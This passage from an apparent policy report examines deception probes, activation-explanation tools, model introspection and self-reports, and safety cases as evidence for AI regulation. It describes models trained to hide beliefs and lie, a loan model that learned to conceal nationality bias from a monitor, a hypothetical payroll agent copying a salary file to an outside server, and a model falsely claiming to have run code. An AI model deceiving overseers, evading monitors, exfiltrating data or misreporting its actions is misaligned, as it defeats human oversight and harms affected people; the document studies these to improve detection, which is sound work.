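A probe can fail on long prompts even when nobody is trying to fool it. The simplest probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens, missed 99.1 percent of the attacks in them. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 ask for help with an attack and score 10 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, so a short attack stands out. But a long prompt contains many stretches that could score high by chance. One design that relied on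 the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts.

The probe worked best as a first check. When Kramár and colleagues passed only the prompts the probe was uncertain about, roughly 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind drew on their findings for the probes it has deployed in Gemini. The researchers add that their techniques do little to stop attackers who keep adapting.

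### Probes for deception

A probe for cyberattacks sorts requests that security experts can read and label, while a probe for deception has to detect whether the model itself is being deceptive. Most researchers report a deception probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

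A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents that had falsified something while using software tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 percent of the cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of harmless turns, and 18.9 percent when it allowed them on 1 percent. These false-alarm rates apply to each turn, and an agent's session has many turns. If the errors were independent, a harmless session of 20 turns would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the 2 percent rate.

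The agents in this test ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of their work. The software company in the screening example, which rents its language model and can't see the activations, could likewise run its transcripts through an open model and probe that. However, such a probe can detect only what the second model can infer from the transcript, so it would miss a Gemini agent's intention if the transcript showed no sign of it.

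The best-known result from 2025 also proved weaker when other researchers checked it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, caught at least 96 percent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The paper described a threshold based on whole answers, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set it from the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell to 73.2 percent.

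### New kinds of lie and larger models

Probes do best on the kind of deception they were trained on. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the best AUROC was 1.000 on familiar data and 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Most of the probes scored above 0.95 on one of the new datasets, where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers had identical wording and only the instructions to the model differed. The best score on the other, where the content of the answer was deceptive, was 0.706.

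More varied training data can partly fix this. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests failed when conditions changed. Training on several writing styles raised their average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from the training data. But a new style is a modest change compared with a new reason to lie. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied examples of deception, its typical accuracy on their tests fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

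These are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies the probe detects and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, measured them on 31 open models, the largest with about a trillion parameters. They instructed or pressured each model to lie about facts it could otherwise state correctly. All four detectors they tested, including two probes, tended to do better on more capable models. This is encouraging for regulators, since the duties are heaviest for the most capable models.

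Lies that a model had learned in training were much harder to detect. The researchers trained 13 models to hide something. One kind treated every user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine word forms in French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On these models, the Apollo probe's typical accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, accuracies of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.52 would mean detection rates of 71, 31 and 5 percent.

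A language model that read the chains of thought did best, at 0.82. That comparison is biased against the probes, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found similar limits when they tested six detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. They set thresholds that flagged 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset. At those thresholds, no detector caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model.

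### What the labels rest on

One dataset in Liars' Bench shows how a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. In it, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it can answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of this kind, so a rule that flags every "I don't know" gets an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

Al Zami and colleagues tested whether their main detectors responded to more than the wording of an answer. They had built the detectors by having models play honest and deceptive characters and comparing the activations. For the test, they kept only cases in which the lie and the honest denial used the same words. On two of the four models, the detectors then did no better than random patterns of activations. The detectors had mostly been responding to the wording. The researchers also built a detector by comparing activations on questions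 the model could answer with those on questions nobody could. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. So activations can contain information about a lie that the text doesn't, but a provider has to run a test like this to show that its detector uses that information.

The labels may be wrong. The dangerous questions in this collection come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test. Cooney and colleagues estimated that roughly a third of its questions may have faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, researchers can mislabel a model's correct answer as a lie. In a related dataset built from the same test, their automated reviewer disagreed with the answer key for 34 percent of the answers labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled as honest.

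Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling a model "deceptive" is a claim about what it believes and intends, which researchers usually can't verify. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. And a model may have learned to produce a false answer by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead without planning to fool anyone.

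Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications, a task close to the credit scoring that the AI Act regulates. Researchers trained the model by rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. Smith and colleagues can't say whether a deception detector should respond to this, because the model may have planned the concealment or merely acquired a habit.

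A regulator doesn't need to settle that question, because the applicants suffer the same discrimination either way, and comparing otherwise identical applications would expose it. The bank could not defend itself by showing that a deception probe had detected nothing.

Intent matters more for models with systemic risk, which might deliberately deceive their developers. Tests for this kind of deception are weakest, because researchers have no confirmed examples of a highly capable model with a dangerous hidden goal and have to build substitutes. To label a substitute as lying, they must first show what it believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is a form of lie detection, so the test sets contain only lies that researchers can already detect in some other way. A capable model might also recognise a test and lie more clumsily in it than in real use. A detection rate measured on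 substitutes is therefore probably best read as an upper estimate of the rate for deception that arises in real use.

### Activations in assessments before release

Developers also examine activations when assessing a model before release. Anthropic analyzed activations during a 2025 safety audit of its model Claude, and Orgad and colleagues cite this as one of the few uses of interpretability with a concrete purpose and evidence of its value. Apollo's type of probe has a poorer record in such assessments. According to Cooney and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that it performed badly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

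Activations could be especially useful for checking behavioural tests. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often included statements that it was under evaluation, which made its good behaviour harder to interpret. A developer could find an activation pattern that accompanies such statements, suppress it and repeat the tests. If the rate of misbehaviour rises from 2 percent in the original runs to 9 percent in the new ones, the original result was probably too favourable. If the rate stays at 2 percent, the developer has a modest reason to trust the original result more.

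Either conclusion needs a control, because suppressing any pattern can damage a model, and a damaged model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to the test. The developer should also suppress random patterns of the same strength and report those results. An outside evaluator with access to the activations could repeat the whole experiment, which is a good reason to ask for that access.

### Tools that turn activations into sentences

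Few regulators can read a table of activations, so tools that describe activations in ordinary language are appealing. Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders, each made up of two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is close to the original.

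This procedure does not check whether the description is true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a singer, Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The tool correctly described the text as being about someone's real name but gave several invented names. A wrong name can still help the second model, because it indicates that a name belongs there.

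The researchers tested Anthropic's tools for four open models. They had a language model split each description the tools produced into separate claims and compare these with the text the original model had read. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. The descriptions were still informative, because another language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

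Lek and colleagues also retrained such tools on three models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as the reconstructions improved. Their alternative training method limits this increase but does not eliminate the problem.

An unsupported claim may still be true, since a model can represent something that the text never mentioned, and finding such things is the reason for reading activations. But a regulator who sees "the applicant is probably over 50" in a tool's description of the activations can't tell whether the screener inferred her age or the tool made it up. The claim justifies changing the clues to her age and rerunning the screener, but it isn't reliable enough to put in a file.

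Activation oracles are related tools that answer questions about another model's activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared one with other methods on tests that included flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, while an outside language model that read only the transcripts reached 0.828. The comparison covers a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, but it suggests that a provider should try using a language model to review transcripts before it pays for a tool that reads activations.

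### Can a clean reading rule out a hidden mechanism?

If a provider searches its model's activations for signs of a dangerous hidden goal and finds none, that result can't support a statement in its Model Report that no such goal exists. A probe responds only to patterns like those in its training data. A typical circuit in Mahale's study contained 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections and concerned one task, so it doesn't show what the other connections do. A mechanism may also stay inactive until a rare trigger appears.

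The search still had some value. Orgad and colleagues argue that even partial insights can rule out particular hypotheses. Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that lie detectors could be one useful tool among several, which they call the weak hope. They consider the strong hope, that lie detectors could justify at least 95 percent confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, well out of reach. Even the strong hope concerns only what a model believes, and they think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it.

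To see how much a probe reading can change evaluators' estimate that a model is lying, suppose the model denies having a harmful goal. Before the search, the evaluators put the probability that it is lying at 10 percent, and their probe has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Detection rate for this kind of lie | Probability of a lie after no flag | Probability of a lie after a flag |
|---|---|---|
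| 71% | 3.2% | 89% |
| 31% | 7.2% | 78% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 36% |

If the probe detects 71 percent of lies and doesn't flag the model's answer, the evaluators can be more than 95 percent confident that the model is not lying. But that rate comes from models that researchers told to lie, and it fell to about 5 percent on models trained to lie. If the evaluators think each rate is equally likely to apply here, the probability that the model is lying is 6.5 percent when the probe flags nothing, which is too high for 95 percent confidence. Running the same probe on a thousand more answers wouldn't help much, because if it can't detect the lie in one answer, it will probably miss it in the others too.

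A flag changes the estimate far more than the absence of one, even when the detection rate is poor, provided that the false-alarm rate really is 1 percent for this model. Providers can measure the false-alarm rate much more easily than the detection rate, because they have plenty of ordinary answers to test. A flag should therefore start an investigation, while the absence of one should carry no more weight than the provider's evidence that the probe would have caught the problem.

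## Using a model's reports about itself as evidence

A model answers questions about itself in plain language that someone can paste straight into a letter or a report. How to check an answer depends on the question.

| What the model is asked | Example | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why it gave an output | Why did this applicant score 41? | Change the factor it names and rerun the model |
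| What state it is in | Do you think this is a test? | Alter the state directly and see whether the report changes |
| Whether it broke a rule | Did you open files outside the applications folder? | Compare the answer with the logs |

The last kind of question, whether the model followed a rule, is the easiest to settle because other software usually records what an agent does. But some rules concern the reasons for a decision, as in "Did you count her age against her?" No log shows which facts affected a score, so the engineer has to test the model's answer like any other explanation.

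### When a report counts as introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model's answer listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and described reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. The other steps sounded plausible, but the researchers think the answer is by far most likely an imitation of the many human accounts of writing in the training data.

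Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. In one of their examples, an older Gemini model estimated its temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. It correctly answered "relatively low" because its recent answers had been consistent. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, since the setting shaped the answers and the answers shaped the estimate.

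Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard. The report must depend on the state it describes through the model's internal processing, so a model that works out its state by reading its own output doesn't qualify. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly require privileged access, meaning the report must draw on something an observer of the input doesn't have. This standard is useful for a regulator too, because a model's statement adds nothing to the transcript if anyone reading the transcript could reach the same conclusion.

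Some apparent successes fail this standard. In one experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, researchers had sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing labelled examples, the model could label new sentences. But a simple classifier that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, did at least as well. In another version, the researchers made the labels independent of the sentences' meaning, and the model then did little better than it would have by always picking the more common label.

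The software company can run a similar check on its screener. It gives the CV and the score of 41 to a different model and asks for the likely reason for the score. If the second model's guesses hold up when the screening is rerun as often as the screener's explanations do, those explanations are no better as evidence than guesses.

Singh and colleagues add a harder condition, that the model must represent its own state as a state and not merely react to it. They note that a rule printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold could detect tampering reliably without any self-monitoring. That distinction matters for the theory of introspection, but a regulator could still use such a rule if someone had measured its error rates.

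### Planting a concept in the activations

A model's report about its internal state is hard to check when nobody knows what that state is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, avoided this problem by creating the state himself. He recorded a Claude model's activations after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

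An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the word, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the nine released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, although that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

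So the reports depended on the planted state at least some of the time. But suppose a model reports a fifth of all injections, never raises a false alarm, and receives an injection in half of its trials. A "yes" then proves that an injection occurred, while a "no" lowers the probability of one only from 50 to 44 percent. In one failed trial where the planted concept was "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

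The explanation also helped the model a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. A company that asks its model such an open question should expect to learn very little.

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell if it intended an output. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When he asked about it, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. After he also planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own. Here that led it to claim it had intended a word that Lindsey wrote, so a model's claim that it meant to do something is weak evidence of intent, even if the model has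 some real access to its past states.

### What the reports respond to

Outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on models with public parameters. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its intelligible answers and Llama in 31.7 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 and 50 of these.

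Both models were much worse at identifying the concept. Qwen named it in at most 13.9 percent of answers and Llama in at most 12.9 percent. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came after about 43 words at one layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but usually can't identify it. On this view, a correct name appears because the planted pattern gradually pushes the text towards that word.

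Injections also made Qwen agree with false statements. At one setting, it claimed in 29 percent of cases that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent of intelligible answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it said yes just as often when asked whether another model had been injected as when asked about itself. At a few layers, it still reported its own injections more often than it said yes to any of these other questions. An investigator who asked only about Qwen's own injections would have badly overestimated its ability to detect them.

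Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injected concept from an unusual prompt. In some trials they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they also labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the two cases apart. A report of interference might therefore mean only that the input was unusual, such as a CV with strange formatting.

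Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the original test can't establish introspection, not that the models lack it. Ferrara (2026) reached a more negative result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. He altered the activations of eight open models while they processed ordinary test questions, then asked each model whether its computation had changed. He compared these runs with sham runs, in which he asked the same thing but changed nothing. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

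On the two models Ferrara studied most closely, a probe could still detect the change from the activations, with accuracies of 96 and 75 percent. It made no errors on 48 test cases when it read a later layer. Ferrara also fine-tuned one of these models to report such changes, and it then answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Before that training, every usable answer from the model had been "no change", although its stated confidence was lower after a real change (an AUROC of 0.647).

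The precise figure of 0.5007 comes from those two models alone. The comparison across all eight has only 508 pairs. None of the models has more than 15 billion parameters, and several often failed to answer in the required format. Ferrara also rescaled or otherwise disturbed activations instead of planting a meaningful concept, so his result doesn't contradict Lindsey's. But it does mean that a company can't trust one model's reports about itself just because another, large model succeeded with one kind of change.

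### How a model produces a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what produces the successes. The researchers found moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered as the assistant that its later training had shaped, so they think this training brings out the ability.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller open models a task with an exact answer. Each prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers planted a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". Because they scored only the first token, the model couldn't infer the answer from text it had already written. The three models picked the right word in an average of 54, 44 and 66 percent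 of trials, against 10 percent for random guessing among the ten words.

These models did raise false alarms, picking a word in 11, 37 and 12 percent of trials on average when nothing had been planted. The hit rates are probably inflated, since the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier runs.

Zou and colleagues then traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. The gate heads influenced whether the model reported any change, and the router heads helped select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the models gave fewer positions and answered "none" more often, even though the router heads still supplied the position.

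This is a concrete reason to distrust denials. A model may answer "none" because it contains no information about a change, or because it contains the information but a closed gate kept it out of the answer. According to Zou and colleagues, Macar's team found a similar mechanism, in which the model answers "no" by default unless evidence of an injection suppresses that answer.

Even a correct report may show less than it seems to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The open model OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6 percent of the time when the change was at the first layer, but only 37.7 percent of the time when it was six layers later. Even before the model had received any training, a simple probe could find the altered sentence in 37 percent of cases, compared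 with 11 percent by chance. Because such a change leaves an obvious trace, a model that detects it hasn't shown that it can report why it gave an applicant 41 points.

### Training models to report on themselves

If reporting is a skill, developers can train it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa, who used light fine-tuning to teach models to notice injected concepts. Their models detected up to 95.5 percent of injections and named 71.2 percent of concepts that were absent from training, with no false positives. The researchers could easily check these reports because they had injected every concept themselves.

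A model's reports of misconduct are harder to test, since nobody plants the misconduct. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to confess to misbehaviour, and Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Daniel Tan (2026) taught models to report hidden objectives. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes these methods as limited to a narrow class of behaviour that the developer fixes in advance. They also can't make a model report what it doesn't know about itself, and a model can describe its actions wrongly without trying to deceive.

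The developer also has to reward the model for reporting accurately whether it broke the rule, which requires cases where the developer already knows the answer. Training teaches the model not to confess if confessing reduces its reward for the task, and rewarding every confession, true or not, teaches it to confess even when it didn't break the rule.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tries to avoid the narrowness by training on many kinds of question. The researchers added an "observer" to the conversation as a third role beside the user and the assistant. The observer runs on the same parameters as the assistant and can draw on the same activations, but training rewards it only for accurate answers about what the assistant does.

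In the first stage, the observer learned from two kinds of example. In some, it had to predict what the assistant would do with a prompt, and the researchers took the correct answer from five sampled responses. In others, they instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the response without seeing the instruction.

In the second stage, the observer had to predict, among other things, how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the input. Suppose the question is whether the screener would give the applicant at least 60 points if her CV had no gap, and it does so in 8 of 10 sampled runs. A prediction of 70 percent is off by 0.1 and gets a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, while a prediction of 20 percent gets a penalty of 0.36. The penalty is therefore lowest when the observer predicts the true frequency.

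The researchers tested the observer on Qwen3.6-27B, with the same kinds of misconduct used to test the activation oracle. The observer had not been trained on any of them.

| Who answers the question about the assistant's conduct | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant after the same training, without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
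| Outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Untrained assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row matters most for privileged access. The larger models were trained on the same questions and answers about Qwen but didn't share its parameters, and they did far worse. This suggests the observer used something inside the model, although it might have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour well without reading any particular state.

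The observer outperformed the best alternative most on flattery and on cases where a model's values had shifted a supposedly neutral estimate. It was about level with the best alternative on invented code runs and claims to be human, and slightly behind on lies about science questions in a dangerous context. The test for cheating had only 40 cases. When the observer reasoned before answering, its average fell to 0.823, possibly because it then had to state a rough percentage.

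That last result, like Ferrara's finding about confidence, suggests a simple improvement: a provider that questions its own model should save the probability the model assigns to each answer. The researchers calculated the 0.907 from these probabilities rather than from the model's final answers. A transcript doesn't show whether the model assigned a "no" 55 percent or 99 percent, so a reviewer can't tell that the 55 percent answer needs a second look.

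The training also raised the AUROC of questioning the assistant directly from 0.776 to 0.892, and the researchers don't know why. They didn't test any model with a hidden goal. They advise developers not to use the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

### A reason for the applicant

The employer that has to answer the applicant under Article 86 might ask the screener why it gave her a score of 41 and paste the reply into a letter. Suppose the reply is that she has no experience with inventory software. That reason is polite and specific, and a human recruiter might well have given it.

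The software company adds two years of such experience to a copy of her CV, reruns it many times and gets a typical score of 44. Without the gap in employment, the typical score is 63. The letter would have led her to take a software course that wouldn't have got her an interview, and would have hidden the factor she might have grounds to contest.

The reply has the same weakness as the account of the elephant poem. The model wrote it after the score, and its training data contains many reasons that people have given for rejecting applicants. Asking ten times doesn't help much. If the model gives ten different reasons, most of them are unreliable, and if it gives the same one each time, it might only have a strong tendency to give that reason.

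The employer can still use the reply, like a chain of thought, to decide what to test, but should base the letter on the reruns. If nobody can run the test, the employer should leave the generated reason out of the letter and state what it can establish, such as the cut-off of 60 and whether anyone read the CV.

A trained observer might make better suggestions, but the company would still need to run the test. Developers can only train the observer on questions they can answer by running the model, such as what would happen without the gap. For one applicant, the company can run the model instead of asking the observer. The observer is more useful when there are 10,000 applicants and the company has to choose which cases to rerun.

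### Admissions and denials

Admissions are more useful in incident reports. Suppose an agent that prepares a company's payroll is asked whether it broke any rules, and it answers that it copied a salary file to an outside server at 2:14 a.m. The investigators look up that minute in the server's log and find the transfer. They can now report the transfer as fact, citing the log. Without the admission, they would have had to search millions of entries for something they didn't know had happened.

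The agent may add that it only wanted to make a backup. No log entry can confirm that, and Lindsey's experiment with "bread" shows that a model can claim an intention it never had. In a root-cause analysis, the provider should distinguish the agent's stated motive from its logged actions and test the motive, for example by giving the agent the same task in a closed environment where a backup already exists.

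If the log shows no transfer, either the log is incomplete or the admission is false. Qwen agreed that it could feel its hands, so false admissions are likely enough to plan for. Investigators should avoid accusatory questions and ask about a few violations that certainly didn't occur. If the agent confesses to those too, its other confessions are weak evidence.

A provider that collects such reports also has to read them, because a specific admission of a serious incident could start the Code's reporting period on the day the provider receives it. The provider would find it hard to justify leaving that admission unread for a month.

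Investigators can't use a denial to narrow their search. To confirm "I broke no rules", they would have to check everything the agent did, after which they would no longer need the denial. They can also expect the same answer from an honest agent, one that lies and one that doesn't know what it did. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked. A record of its tool calls would have immediately shown that the claim was false.

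Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of 10,000 sessions. It reports 40 of these violations and falsely reports a violation in 50 of the other sessions.

| Answer | Sessions | Real violations | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 90 | 40 | 44% |
| Denial | 9,910 | 60 | 0.6% |

Before the agent is questioned, the probability of a violation in a given session is 1 percent. An admission raises it to 44 percent, and reviewers can then check the logs of the 90 sessions with admissions to determine which ones contain violations. A denial lowers the probability only to 0.6 percent, and more than half of the violations are in sessions where the agent denied everything.

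Training can make denials more informative. If the agent admitted 90 of the 100 violations, only about 0.1 percent of its denials would be false. A provider that offers a denial as reassurance should therefore state how often the model admits violations that its staff have staged or found by other means. A rate measured on careless mistakes is weak evidence of how often a model will admit violations it has a reason to conceal.

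## Assembling an evidence file and judging it

Thousands of test results may still not show a regulator whether a provider has met its duties, so it helps to start by turning each duty into a claim that testing could disprove. The claim that a hiring screener is fair is too vague to test, so the provider might instead claim that removing a gap in employment rarely lifts an applicant over the cut-off. Anyone with access to the screener can check this. Once the provider knows which evidence would test the claim, it can decide whether an internal signal adds anything.

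### A file for the CV screener

Suppose the software company releases a new version of its screener in January 2028, after the rules for hiring systems take effect. The company rents the language model and sees only summaries of the chain of thought. The employer is responsible for the last duty in the table but needs the company's help to meet it.

| Duty | Claim to be shown | Main evidence | What an internal signal adds | What a reviewer should ask for |
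|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A gap in employment rarely decides the result | Reruns of CVs with and without the gap | Summaries that mention gaps suggest what to test | Reruns on CVs that the reviewer supplies |
| Interpretable output (Article 13) | Recruiters can recognise wrong scores | Recruiters' results with and without the instructions | Nothing, unless the screener shows its reasons to recruiters | Results from recruiters outside the company |
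| Human oversight (Article 14) | Recruiters overrule wrong scores in daily work | Fictitious CVs with wrong scores, mixed into a normal day's work | A summary that misstates a CV can alert the recruiter | Results from a busy week |
| Logs (Article 12) | The company can reconstruct a score | Reruns of old CVs from their log entries | A saved summary may help to locate a fault | A rerun of a score that the reviewer picks |
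| Monitoring (Article 72) | The company notices when scores get worse | Monthly ratings by a panel of recruiters | A monitor that reads summaries can pick extra CVs for the panel | The latest alert and what staff did about it |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Staff can trace a harmful pattern to its cause in time to report it | A timed drill with a planted fault | The model's own explanation offers leads | The record of the drill |
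| Explanation to the applicant (Article 86) | The employer can name what decided the result | Reruns with one factor changed | The model's own explanation suggests factors to change | A sample letter and the runs behind it |

To test the claim about gaps, the engineers collect 300 CVs that have a gap between two jobs. They copy each CV and extend the earlier job in the copy to close the gap. They score every version ten times and take the median. In 62 of the 300 pairs, the copy reaches the cut-off of 60 and the original does not. The summaries mention the gap in only 20 of those 62 cases, so engineers who relied on the summaries would have missed the other 42.

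The engineers also need to know how often a score crosses the cut-off by chance. They score the original CVs ten more times without changing anything, and 3 of the 300 reach 60 after falling short before.

The difference comes from a line in the scoring instructions that rewards continuous experience. The engineers delete the line and repeat the comparison on 300 new CVs, because a fix may work only on the cases that prompted it. Now 5 pairs cross the cut-off, close to the number that chance produced. The company can file its claim, but the claim does not cover applicants with gaps of more than five years, because only 12 of the new CVs had gaps that long.

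The company should keep the failed first round in the file, even though it is embarrassing, because it shows that the test can detect this fault. A reviewer could not know that if every round had passed.

Schnurr wants providers to add what they learn from one deployer to the instructions they give all deployers. If a hospital finds that the screener underrates nurses who trained abroad, the provider should tell every other employer that uses it, even if the problem is too small to count as a serious incident.

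### Safety cases

The provider of a model with systemic risk must show that the risks are acceptable overall. No single test can show this, so the provider needs an argument that connects the test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as a way for AI developers to explain why they consider a system safe enough.

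A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe if our staff use it". The developer breaks this into smaller claims, explains why they add up to the top claim, and supports each with evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence into seven families, including experiments, expert judgement, data from real use, and mechanistic evidence, where circuits would belong. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a step in the argument might fail.

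*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes four ways a developer can argue that a model is safe. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it could cause one but reliably wouldn't, or that a trusted AI system judges it safe. Each argument is harder to defend than the one before. Developers have mostly relied on inability, but they lose that option as their models become more capable.

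Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that such harm would require both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which is roughly a model's understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. Showing that Gemini lacked either one would therefore be enough, and the company offered test results on both.

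*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers that took about four person-months. They found that the safety case did not define "severe harm", and they could not tell whether "internal deployment" might include all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both were accidents, and a model that intended harm would have to get its faulty update past the same checks. But those checks failed without anyone trying to fool them, so the examples do weaken the argument.

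Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did badly on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They applied the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether Google DeepMind had used the document for one. Their verdict is therefore harsh for a research paper, but a provider should expect its Model Report to be judged the same way.

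### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because models become more complex in unexpected ways with each new level of capability.

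The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automated graders that score the model's work during training should not see its chain of thought, and developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover a model in use.

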